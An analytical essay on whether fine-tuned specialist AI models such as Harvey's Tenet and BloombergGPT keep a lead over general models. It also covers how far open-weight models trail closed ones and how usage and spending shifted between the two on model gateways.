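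Frontier models did poorly on legal tasks at first. In *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) tested several on a private set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 7.1 per cent of the tasks at about $50.90 and 22 minutes per task. GPT-5.5 passed 2.1 per cent.

### The June experiments

In June, Harvey and Fireworks tested open models on 100 tasks chosen to mirror the full benchmark. To adapt Kimi K2.6, they ran it on LAB tasks, kept the attempts that met the requirements, and used them for supervised fine-tuning.

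| | Tasks passed, of 100 | Requirements met | Cost of 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 91.1% | $954 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 89.2% | $560 |
| GLM 5.1, unadapted | 12 | 89.2% | $121 |
| Kimi K2.6, unadapted | 11 | 86.3% | $75 |
| Kimi K2.6, adapted | 15 | 87.6% | $84 |

The adapted model passed one more task than Opus 4.7 and cost less than a tenth as much. The one-task lead is meaningless because it is the smallest that could have occurred. Both models attempted the same tasks, so only the tasks that one passed and the other failed can separate them. A lead of one means the number of such tasks was odd, so one model had to lead by at least one.

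The standard errors also suggest that the result is compatible with parity but doesn't establish it. The difference between 15 and 14 per cent on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 5 points if we treat the two sets of results as separate samples. The true difference could then plausibly lie anywhere between a 9-point lead for Opus and an 11-point lead for the adapted model. The share of requirements met is more informative because it draws on thousands of judgements, and it favours Opus, which missed 8.9 per cent of the requirements, compared with 12.4 per cent for the adapted model.

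The difference in cost is far too large to be chance, but adaptation did not cause it, since the unadapted Kimi model cost even less, at $75. Adaptation may have added four passes for an extra $9, although a gain of four on 100 tasks could also be chance. Artificial Analysis, an outside tester, later found a similar price gap between unadapted models. Its *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports that the open GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.8's score of 7.5 per cent in July at about 15 per cent of the cost.

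Reinforcement learning raised the share of requirements that Kimi K2.6 met to 88.6 per cent. But Fireworks scored the model on the same 100 tasks throughout training, and the score jumped from 86.4 to 88.2 per cent between two consecutive steps near the end. The final figure may therefore be partly due to chance in when training stopped.

The highest score in June came from a combination of models that involved no training. GLM 5.1, an open model, did the work and could ask Opus 4.7 for advice, which it did an average of 0.83 times per task. The pair passed 18 tasks for $368. Their lead over Opus alone is also within the margin of error, but the arrangement affects how revenue is divided. Running GLM alone cost $121, so at most about $247 of the bill went to Anthropic, compared with $954 when Opus did everything.

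Scores from different versions of the test can't be compared directly. Opus 4.7 passed 7.1 per cent of tasks at $50.90 each in May and 14 per cent at $9.54 each in June. Reported scores for the same base model also differ. Applied Compute, another of Harvey's training partners, reports that reinforcement learning raised GLM-5.1 from 85.3 to 91.3 per cent of requirements met, ahead of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fireworks had measured the unadapted GLM-5.1 at 89.2 per cent. If that is the right baseline, the gain shrinks from 6 points to 2.1.

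### Tenet

Harvey's more ambitious attempt was Tenet, the LoRA adaptation of Kimi K3 that took two months to train on about 150 chips. At each step, the model tried eight assignments eight times each. A judge model, Kimi 2.6, scored every attempt on the share of requirements it met and the number of legal issues it resolved, with a bonus for meeting every requirement. Training then made the model's work more like the better attempts at each assignment and less like the worse ones, with a small preference for shorter work. Harvey used synthetic, public and expert-written material but no customer data.

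Fireworks gives the main results, in per cent:

| | Kimi K3 | Tenet | How the two scores were obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAB | 10.8 | 19.7 | Different testers |
| LAB Contracts | 9.3 | 11.3 | Harvey ran both |
| APEX Agents (corporate law) | 58.8 | 74.0 | Different testers and harnesses |
| Redline Bench | 49.3 | 55.5 | Tenet run with the benchmark's standard tools |

Tenet cost $5.92 per LAB task and Kimi K3 cost $5.62. Since Tenet passes more tasks, its cost per passed task is lower, at about $30 compared with about $52 for Kimi K3. However, nobody knows in advance which tasks will pass, so a lawyer would still have to check all of Tenet's work to find the fifth that is complete.

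The LAB result probably reflects a real improvement, but its size is uncertain. Harvey measured Tenet's score itself and took the base model's score from the testing company Vals AI. The private set has 120 tasks, so if each model tried each task once, the gain of 8.9 points has a margin of error of about 9 points. The score of the base model, Kimi K3, also depends on who measures it. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which uses a revised version of the test, puts it at 12.9 per cent, and Mercor's *Harvey LAB* puts it at 14.9. Against Mercor's figure, Tenet's gain would be less than 5 points.

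Harvey claims the best score of any model on LAB Contracts. The test has only 50 tasks, so the two-point gain over the base model amounts to one task.

The 15-point gain on APEX Agents comes partly from training and partly from the harness, the software in which the model runs. The unadapted Kimi K3 scores 67.5 per cent in Harvey's own harness, which Harvey also used for Tenet, so training contributed 6.5 points and the harness 8.7. For the rival models, Harvey used scores published by Mercor, the company behind the test. Harvey discloses that its harness would have raised Claude Fable 5's score by 7.7 per cent and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 4.2 per cent.

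Fireworks stresses that Tenet was not trained on APEX Agents or Redline Bench, so its gains on them are better evidence of a general skill in legal work. Redline Bench, a contract negotiation test made by Crosby, is the stronger evidence of the two. Harvey ran Tenet in Crosby's standard harness, which differs from the one used in training, and Tenet still gained 6.2 points. APEX Agents is not fully independent of Tenet, because Mercor, which made the benchmark, also helped Harvey build the expert training data.

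### Outside scores and better-equipped rivals

Tenet does not appear on Vals AI's leaderboard of 19 November 2026, where Google's Gemini 4 Argon leads with 27.1 per cent. Meta's Muse Ember and Muse Spark Open follow with 25 per cent each, and Muse Ember costs only 12 cents a task. Seven general models scored higher than the 19.7 per cent that Harvey reported for Tenet. The comparison is rough, because Harvey had since removed 17 impossible requirements and Vals AI had improved the harness. Tenet's score was good for its base model, but the comparison still shows that models not sold as legal specialists can match it.

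Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest general models available, scored only 5 per cent on the same leaderboard. Passing LAB evidently requires exhaustive checking, which generally capable models don't always do. Reinforcement learning can teach such habits, which may be why it helped Kimi K3 so much.

A long checklist can also reward a report for including more statements, since some will satisfy the requirements even if others are false. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives no credit for any task with a serious invented claim. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96 per cent of the requirements but scored only 8.9 per cent because it averaged 1.68 such claims per task. GPT-6.2 Astra met fewer requirements, 93.8 per cent, but scored 15 per cent because it invented almost nothing. Harvey's published LAB scores for Tenet don't include this check, which matters because Tenet's training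 rewarded it for satisfying checklists.

The highest score on that leaderboard, 20.8 per cent, belongs to a frontier model specialised without retraining. Riley (2026) explains in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* that OpenAI combined its general model with an index of American legal sources and instructions for legal analysis. The original version of Astra for Law answered 54 per cent of 200 legal research questions correctly, compared with 38.7 per cent for the same model with ordinary web search. OpenAI chose that benchmark, but a 15-point difference on 200 questions is well beyond chance. The later version's lead over plain GPT-6.2 Astra on Artificial Analysis' test is less certain because it amounts to about seven tasks out of 120.

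Adapted legal models should have to outperform systems like OpenAI's Astra for Law, but most published tests compare them with a general model that has a prompt and some basic tools. Astra for Law also shows that better legal performance can leave a customer fully dependent on a frontier developer. Every ChatGPT Enterprise customer can now request access to it, according to OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026).

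### Medical models against their own bases

Adaptation has a weaker record when the extra training uses mainly public text. For several years, researchers continued pre-training open models on medical papers and reported better scores on medical exams. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, retested seven of these language models against their base models. They chose the best prompt for each model and counted a win only if it exceeded the margin of error. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models beat their bases in 12.1 per cent of comparisons, tied in 49.8 per cent and lost in 38.2 per cent. Without those two precautions, the medical models' results looked considerably better.

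All of those models are now obsolete, but the study is still a useful warning about method. It also suggests that the gains were so small because general models had probably already learned much of the medical material used to adapt them.

Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models on clinical tasks*. They chose tests that were unlikely to be in the medical models' training data, including case puzzles from medical journals. On one set of cases, a large medical model, OpenBioLLM-70B, scored 66.4 per cent and the general Llama 3 model of the same size scored 65 per cent. On another set, a small medical model scored 30 per cent and its general counterpart scored 64.3 per cent. The small medical model appears to have forgotten how to follow instructions, which would make it fail a test regardless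 of its medical knowledge.

Medical adaptation can work when it supplies something the base model lacks. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes open models adapted from its general Gemma 3 models using medical images and text. On tasks outside their training data, they improved on their base models by 2.6 to 10 per cent in answering questions about medical images and by 15.5 to 18.1 per cent in identifying findings on chest X-rays. Google reported these figures about its own models, but the larger gains on X-rays make sense because ordinary web data contain far fewer labelled X-rays than medical articles.

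The same explanation fits the other tests, where training added something the base model had not already absorbed. Bridgewater's investors had never published their judgements, and public SQL data contained so many errors that a model could hardly have learned the task properly from it. Harvey's simulated assignments gave Kimi K3 practice at a kind of work that people seldom record step by step. A company deciding whether to adapt a model can learn more by considering what its data would add than by considering its industry.

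### General ability

None of these tests suggests that adapting a model for one field makes it stronger in general. Harvey aimed to avoid losing ability, and it seems to have succeeded within law. It reports that Tenet held its level on several tests of legal knowledge, including LegalBench, a collection of 162 short legal tasks. On the hardest questions in PRBench, which covers law and finance, Tenet scored 36.8 per cent and its base model scored 36.0, a difference too small to count as an improvement. Mercor independently ran one of the knowledge tests on Tenet, using 100 tasks that Harvey could not see. This was the most independent test of Tenet, but it measured knowledge the model already had, and the evidence for its new skills comes from Harvey's own runs.

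All of those tests cover professional work, so they can't show whether Tenet became worse at other tasks, such as programming. Thomson Reuters tested its Thomson model more widely and reported broad gains with almost no forgetting, although the coding and robustness scores fell. The tests of Bridgewater's two models are even narrower than Tenet's. The firm has little reason to care whether its document-sorting model can still write an essay, as long as it uses another model for everything else.

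## How long a specialised model keeps its lead

A benchmark score shows which model is ahead on the day of the test. A company that spends months adapting a model also needs to know how long it will stay useful as general models improve. Two early attempts, one in finance and one in law, suggest that this can be less than a year.

### BloombergGPT

In March 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg announced a language model for finance. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 50-billion-parameter model was trained from scratch instead of adapted from an existing one. The training data combined 363 billion tokens of financial text with 345 billion tokens of general text, so that the model would be strong in finance without being weak elsewhere. Training took about 53 days on 512 Nvidia A100 chips. *FinGPT* (2023), which proposed an open alternative, puts the cost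 at $2.67 million.

Wu and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with three general models with public weights, GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM. BloombergGPT came first on four of five public financial tasks. On Bloomberg's own tests of sentiment towards companies and countries, it averaged 62.5, while the best of the other three averaged 35.8.

But OpenAI released GPT-4 that same month. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, ran OpenAI's models on the five public tasks and added results for small models that other researchers had trained for one task each. The scores are out of 100:

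| Task | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Small single-task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about company accounts | 43.4 | 59.9 | 76.5 | 61.2 |
| Sentiment in news and social media | 75.1 | 78.3 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Sentiment in financial news sentences | 51 | 79 | 86 | 84 |
| Sorting commodity headlines | 82.2 | 74.8 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 51.5 | 56.7 | 82.7 |

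GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks. The comparison is imperfect, because Li and colleagues copied BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper, and Bloomberg had split some of the datasets in its own way. Outsiders also could not run GPT-4 on Bloomberg's internal tests, where BloombergGPT had its widest lead. Still, the 33-point gap on questions about company accounts is too large for these problems to explain.

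BloombergGPT probably never had a lead over GPT-4. Its training took about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's took roughly 90 times as many. BloombergGPT's data were also less exclusive than its name suggests. About 82 per cent of the financial text came from the web, and Bloomberg's own journalism and analysis made up only 0.7 per cent of the whole training set. The model's largest advantage in predicting unseen text was on company filings. Most filings are public, so a developer of general-purpose models could collect them too.

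The small models, which had very narrow training, beat GPT-4 on tasks where a broad financial model did not. One led by 9 points on headlines and another by 26 on finding names. The name-finding model had trained on agreements very like those in the test, and the same method scored only 17.2 after training on ordinary text.

### Harvey's first custom model

Harvey, a legal software company, started its first attempt from a much stronger base. According to OpenAI's customer story *Harvey*, the company first tried retrieval and OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and found that neither could handle open-ended case-law research. OpenAI then helped it train a custom version of GPT-4 on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens, starting with Delaware cases and expanding to all American case law.

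In 97 per cent of comparisons, lawyers at ten of the largest law firms preferred the custom model's answers to GPT-4's. Winston Weinberg, one of Harvey's founders, said this was usually because the answers were longer and more complete. Readers may prefer longer answers even when they are no better, but OpenAI also reports an 83 per cent increase in factual responses.

In August 2024, Harvey published its own test, described in *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024). Lawyers wrote a marking scheme for each task, with points for what a good answer needs and deductions for faults such as invented facts. The score estimates how much of a lawyer-quality piece of work the model completes. Harvey's proprietary models scored 74 per cent. General models of that period, such as GPT-4o, scored about 60 per cent, according to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026).

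The lead lasted less than nine months. In May 2025, Harvey (2025) announced that seven models, three of them from developers other than OpenAI, outperformed the system it had originally benchmarked. Artificial Lawyer's *GPT-5 Tops Harvey’s BigLaw Bench Eval* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 89.2 per cent that August.

Later accounts claim more than the evidence supports. Sacra's *Harvey Shifts To Workflow Moat* claims that the new reasoning models forced Harvey to scrap its fine-tuned model, and Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS* names Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the models that beat it. Harvey's announcement mentions neither a scrapped model nor the case-law model. Harvey ran the seven newer models inside its own software, which it had tuned for them. The result therefore shows that Harvey's software with a new general model beat Harvey's earlier system,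 but not that the new models could have done so without that software.

The best score by a general model rose by about 29 points in the 15 months between GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025), or about 2 points a month. At that pace, general models would take roughly seven months to gain the 14 points by which Harvey originally led. Some of that lead probably came from Harvey's software, so the training alone may have produced a smaller one.

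Case law was also poor material for a lasting advantage, because most of it is public. One of the general datasets that Bloomberg used in 2023 already contained 10.8 billion tokens of American court opinions from the FreeLaw archive, about as many as Harvey added.

Being overtaken did make Harvey less dependent on a single supplier. Once several developers' models were good enough at law, Harvey added Anthropic's and Google's models to OpenAI's and could send each task to the model that suited it best.

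### Private knowledge and repeated training

An adapted model can keep its advantage if that advantage depends on knowledge that never becomes public. CMS reports a *Financial Times* argument that models built for a whole profession soon fall behind, while training on one firm's private judgement may give a longer-lasting advantage. Bridgewater's expert labels are an example of such private judgement.

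Keeping knowledge private only partly protects a specialised model's lead, though, because newer general models may make better use of the same knowledge when a customer supplies it in a prompt. Private knowledge can also go out of date. *FinGPT* points out that financial markets change so fast that a model may soon need expensive retraining.

The other way to keep an advantage is to repeat the training on each better base model. C3 AI has done this across five generations of open models, teaching each one the company's own programming system. A LoRA correction or a retrained set of weights fits only the base model it came from, so C3 AI has to discard most of the result each time. But it can reuse the inputs, which Lorica lists as proprietary code, documentation, feedback from live products and internal tests. The resulting model, Narwhal, handles coding, documentation and customer support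 for C3 AI's products. The company's wider platform can use any supplier's model.

If adaptation adds about the same gain each time, repeating it lets the specialised model improve along with the base models. But the gain can shrink, because a better base model may already have some of the ability that the training used to add, as happened with medical text. Lorica gives no scores for the five generations, so his account shows that C3 AI thought the work worth repeating, but not whether its advantage stayed the same size.

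A company that repeats the adaptation also depends on how quickly open models improve. If the best open model is several months behind the best closed one, adaptation has to make up that difference before it puts the company ahead.

### How far open models trail

Researchers measure the capability lag by taking the best open-weight model and finding when a closed model first reached the same level. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on 3 December 2026 with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

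Measuring the lag on a single date can mislead. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November, but the lag then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. Epoch AI reduces this problem by averaging the lag over several months. On its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the best open models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026.

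Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, measured the lag by task length instead. The testing organisation METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's data and estimates a lag of 4.4 months.

The lag is longer for some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity and about 7 months for understanding photographs of furniture assembly:

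| Measure | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, best open-weight model | December 2026 | 3.1 months |
| Raschka, best American open-weight model | December 2026 | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |

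All these figures are less precise than they look. On Epoch AI's index, the open model Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5, and the margin of error on its score covers both. When it came out, Kimi was more than eight months behind if it matches GPT-5, or five months behind if it matches Gemini 3 Pro.

Forecasts from such data are even less reliable. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on Artificial Analysis' main index and projected that the lag would reach zero on the date in the title. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag over 18 measures had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka happened to measure the lag on 3 December 2026, and it was still three months on a closely related index.

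### Why a steady lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months says how old the matching closed model is. It doesn't say how much better the newest one has become. If the task length that closed models can handle doubles every D months and open models trail by L months, the ratio between the two is

2^(L/D)

With Mozilla's figures, L is 4.4 and D is 5.5, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If closed models manage 12-hour tasks, open models manage tasks of about 7 hours. After another 5.5 months at the same pace, closed models would manage 24-hour tasks and open models tasks of about 14 hours. The lag and the ratio would be unchanged, but the difference would have doubled from about 5 hours to about 10. A company with 20-hour projects would then have a closed model that could often complete them, but no open model that could.

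A company that needs only two-hour tasks would see no such change, since both kinds of model have long been able to do them. The lag therefore matters most for open-ended work, where better models keep making more valuable uses possible. For this reason, Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up".

Gaps measured in index points in different years may not be comparable, because the scale can change. In 2025, Epoch AI reported a lag of three months and about 7 points, which it said was similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. In its 2026 table, those two models are less than 3 points apart. The 8-point lag it reported in May 2026 is therefore not evidence that the gap grew.

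An average can also hide large differences between tasks. Mozilla found the open Kimi K3 level with leading closed models at building websites and close behind in some work with command-line tools. But on a test of professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63 per cent of the time. On a test of finding several facts in a million tokens of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41. Lawyers and analysts often need these abilities, so the general lag probably understates how much an adapted model has to improve to catch up in their fields.

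### Unreleased models and AI-assisted research

Raschka points out that closed developers may have reached the matching scores earlier with private models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would mean it waited about 114 days before releasing Fable.

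Raschka counts an open model from the day its weights become public, which is some time after its developer finished training it. The delay between training and release at closed developers therefore adds to their lead only by the amount it exceeds the same delay at open developers. Adding the full 114 days to Raschka's 93, for a lag of nearly seven months, would overstate the difference.

An unreleased model also can't take customers from a specialised one. It does affect who holds the strongest general models, and it could affect later competition through the research feedback loop Korinek and Vipra describe. Open developers can use AI in their research too, including closed models already on sale, so their tools would trail a closed developer's by the delay before release. But they need computing power to test the ideas those tools produce, and chip limits restrict the Chinese companies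 behind most of the leading open models.

As an invented example, suppose such a loop starts when open models are four months behind closed ones, and AI tools raise the pace of closed developers by 50 per cent and that of open developers by 20 per cent. After a year, closed developers have made 18 months of progress at the old pace and open developers 14.4, so the gap has grown from 4 months of old-pace progress to 7.6. The calendar lag has risen less, to 5.1 months, because closed developers now make 7.6 months of old-pace progress in that time.

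That makes the theory hard to test. Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, and Raschka's figure for December is about three, though on a different index. These figures don't clearly show that the lag is widening. But a rise from four months to five would be within the uncertainty of the measurements, even if the underlying gap had nearly doubled.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may also pull ahead by running reinforcement learning directly on feedback from users. A developer whose model runs on other companies' machines sees much less of how people use it.

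Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest case that open models will keep catching up. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and choose different benchmarks for each. In every era, a closed developer jumps ahead with a new method, and then others work out what it did and copy it, sometimes by training on its model's answers. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, and 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of the agentic era. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

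Three eras are too few to establish such a pattern, and the result depends on which model the time is measured from. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own agentic tests, and open models took six months to pass it. Measured from GPT-5.2, the time fell by less than a third between the last two eras. Longer histories also show different trends. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the lag on Artificial Analysis' main index falling from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. On Raschka's index, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind two years later.

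Benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, but SemiAnalysis still prefers Fable for its daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software and partly to developers training on tasks that closely resemble public tests.

On balance, open models have repeatedly matched each level of performance that closed models reached within months, and AI-assisted research has not visibly changed that. The evidence that the lag is shrinking towards zero is much weaker. A company planning to adapt an open model can expect that model to be three to seven months behind closed ones, depending on the work.

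### When adaptation arrives in time

Suppose adaptation makes a model as good at a company's work as a general model would become after G more months of progress. The work takes D months to deliver, and the best open base model trails the best closed one by L months. If both kinds of model improve steadily, then on delivery

lead over the best unadapted open model = G − D

lead over the best closed model = G − D − L

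The first lead is smaller than G because open models improve while the company is training. The second is smaller still because the company started from a weaker base. Harvey's Tenet took about two months to train, so D might be 2. With a lag of three months, the results are:

| Gain from adaptation (G) | Against the best open model | Against the best closed model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Level | 3 months behind |
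| 4 months | 2 months ahead | 1 month behind |
| 7 months | 5 months ahead | 2 months ahead |
| 12 months | 10 months ahead | 7 months ahead |

A gain of two months is worthless here, because the company could have waited and downloaded a new open model that was just as good. A gain of four months may be worth having if cost or confidentiality prevents the company from using a closed model. The company needs a gain of more than five months to beat the best closed model. With a gain of seven months, roughly Harvey's lead in 2024, it would stay ahead for two months.

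Whether a two-month lead is long enough depends on how much the company earns from it. If each round of training costs $150,000 and the better model brings in an extra $60,000 a month while it leads, the company earns $120,000 in two months and loses money. If it could deliver the model in one month instead of two, it would lead for three months and earn $180,000. A repeatable process helps most here, because a company that already has clean data and reliable tests can start training as soon as a better base model appears.

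Faster general progress would shorten a specialised model's lead. If general models improved 50 per cent faster, a gain that would have taken them seven months would take 4.7. If the lag and delivery time stayed the same, the adapted model would be slightly behind the best closed model on the day it was ready.

The calculation assumes that general models will eventually learn whatever the adaptation taught. They may never learn knowledge that stays private, in which case G has no fixed limit. A delay of two months would matter little to a firm whose experts' judgements appear in no one else's training data, as long as a closed model can't do equally well with those judgements in its prompt. A company also doesn't need a lead if its task has a fixed standard that the adapted model already meets. It can keep using an old model for years if that model remains the cheapest way to do the job.

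## What usage and spending data show

During 2026, customers moved a lot of work to cheaper models. By the end of the summer, open-weight models processed more than half of all tokens on two platforms that sell access to many developers' models. Closed models still accounted for most of the revenue.

Nobody publishes complete sales figures for AI models, so the evidence comes from companies that each see part of the market. The most detailed figures come from gateways, services that pass requests from a customer's software to many models through one connection. A gateway's operator can count the tokens each model processes and estimate what they cost. Investors' reports and records of business payments cover some of the spending that gateways miss.

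### The market in 2025

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines daily figures from OpenRouter, the leading gateway, with company-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models.

The number of developers whose models had appeared on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025, and the number of companies hosting models rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 a year later. Most of the new developers offered open models, while the number with closed models stayed at 10 from April. The developer count includes some that had modified another company's open model, so it overstates how many could build a base model themselves.

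By December, at least ten hosts offered each of 14 open models, while most closed models had only one host. To compare prices, Demirer and colleagues took 152 models and estimated how price varied with measured ability, openness and other features. Being open lowered the logarithm of the price by about 2, which means that an open model cost

e⁻² = 0.135

times as much as a closed model with the same score, or about 87 per cent less. Other versions of the calculation put the discount between 85 and 91 per cent.

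Despite this discount, open models did not win most of the market. The paper's introduction puts their share of tokens consistently below 30 per cent, but its detailed account shows the share rising from 25 per cent in January to 45 per cent in August, then falling back to 25 per cent by December after Elon Musk's xAI released a fast and cheap closed model for coding. Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for the low share. The ability score may miss things that customers care about, or customers may value open models less because of weaker brands, privacy worries or poorer support.

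In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue looked for cases on OpenRouter where customers used a closed model although an open one was cheaper and scored higher. Moving that usage to the better open model would have cut average prices by more than 70 per cent. They estimate that doing the same across the whole market would have saved customers $24.8 billion in 2025.

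That figure probably overstates the waste. It is based on test scores taken at face value and leaves out the cost of trying a new model and switching to it. It also depends on a very broad definition of the market. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate that businesses were spending only $8.4 billion a year on direct access to models in mid-2025, so most of the supposed savings must come from other parts of the market, where OpenRouter's prices may be a poor guide.

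Most customers did not use the strongest models. In December, nine-tenths of the tokens ran on models that scored about 0.6 or less, on a scale where the best model scored above 0.7. The models that programmers used averaged 0.51, and those that translators used averaged 0.32. This supports the premise that a weaker model is often good enough, although price as well as need affected those choices.

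Demirer and colleagues also estimate that when several hosts offer the same open model, a host that cuts its price by 10 per cent gains only about 11 or 12 per cent more usage, leaving its revenue almost unchanged. If customers cared only about price, the host would gain far more. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, and customers may take time to react. If identical copies of one model are not a perfect commodity, models from different developers are even less likely to be.

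### Open models take most of the volume

The 2025 figures describe a much smaller market. OpenRouter processed a little over 100 trillion tokens in all of 2025. By autumn 2026, AI agents alone were using 130.9 trillion a week there, according to Menlo Ventures' annual report on business spending, *2026* (2026). The venture capital firm has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter.

Market share on OpenRouter also shifted from closed to open models. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), which compiles the platform's daily figures for the ten largest developers, reports that closed models' share fell from 60% in March 2026 to 40% by mid-June, with open models making up the rest.

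Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, saw a similar change on its own gateway. Open models had less than 10 per cent of its tokens in December 2025 and 56 per cent in August 2026, as Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, reports. In October, heise online (2026) put the newest figure above 70 per cent. The open share of spending rose as well, but from a very low base:

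| 2026 | Open share of tokens | Open share of estimated spending | Average closed price divided by average open price |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | under 4% | more than 9.8 |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 6.0 |
| August | 56% | 14% | 7.8 |

The last column follows from the other two. Dividing a group's share of spending by its share of tokens gives its price relative to the gateway's average. For August,

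open: 14 / 56 = 0.25

closed: 86 / 44 = 1.95

open price relative to closed: 0.25 / 1.95 = 0.128

The average open token therefore cost about an eighth as much as the average closed one. Menlo Ventures found a similar result for a different group of customers. Open models had 19 per cent of business usage and 4 per cent of spending, which implies that they cost a little under a fifth as much as closed models for the same usage.

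A few heavy users may account for much of the open-model use. In June, when open models had 29 per cent of Vercel's tokens, only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran one in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Power over specialised work would be spreading more widely if the number of customers using open models had grown as fast as the number of tokens those models process.

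### What the price gap means

The one-eighth ratio compares two groups of very different models, so a buyer cannot use it to estimate what an equally good open model would cost. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that in July the Chinese developer DeepSeek's cheapest model, V4 Flash, handled nearly a fifth of all tokens on the gateway at about a sixteenth of the average price, which works out to only about 1 per cent of spending. Two stronger open models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, handled significant volume at more than eleven times DeepSeek's rate per token, and they account for the whole rise in open models' share of spending that month.

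The discount on open models shrinks near the top of the capability range. In September, Mozilla found the best open model three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis' main index, at 60 per cent of the price. It also lists an open model that scored two points below Claude Fable 5 at 30 per cent of the price. These savings of 40 and 70 per cent are still large, but smaller than the 87 per cent that Demirer and colleagues estimated for 2025.

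Tokens are also an inconsistent measure of work. Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor, K2.5, mostly because customers gave it longer jobs. If an open model costs one-eighth as much per token as a closed one but needs three times as many tokens for the same job, the job costs about two-fifths as much. Using more tokens for the same work also increases a model's market share when share is measured in tokens.

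The August figures offer a rough test of whether cheap open models are forcing closed developers to lower their prices. The average price per token on the gateway fell by 23.2 per cent that month, according to Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. If July's average price is set at 1, open tokens cost 0.24 in July and closed tokens 1.43. Had both prices stayed the same while the open share rose from 36 to 56 per cent, the August average would have been

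0.56 × 0.24 + 0.44 × 1.43 = 0.76

The change in what customers bought is therefore enough to explain the entire fall. The same arithmetic implies that the average price of a closed token rose by about 5 per cent. Closed developers may not have raised any prices, since customers probably moved their cheapest closed work to open models and kept the expensive work on closed ones. But the figures show no sign that closed developers responded with a general price cut.

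Vercel values every request at the developer's published price, so private discounts would not show up in its data. It also counts only four developers as open (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), so the calculation above treats Alibaba's Qwen models as closed. Databricks, which sells data software to large companies, uses a broader definition for its own gateway that includes Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OpenAI's open models. Databricks also prices text that a model has already processed at the lower rate developers charge for it. Agents send the same material repeatedly, so this choice can noticeably affect spending shares.

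### Where the money goes

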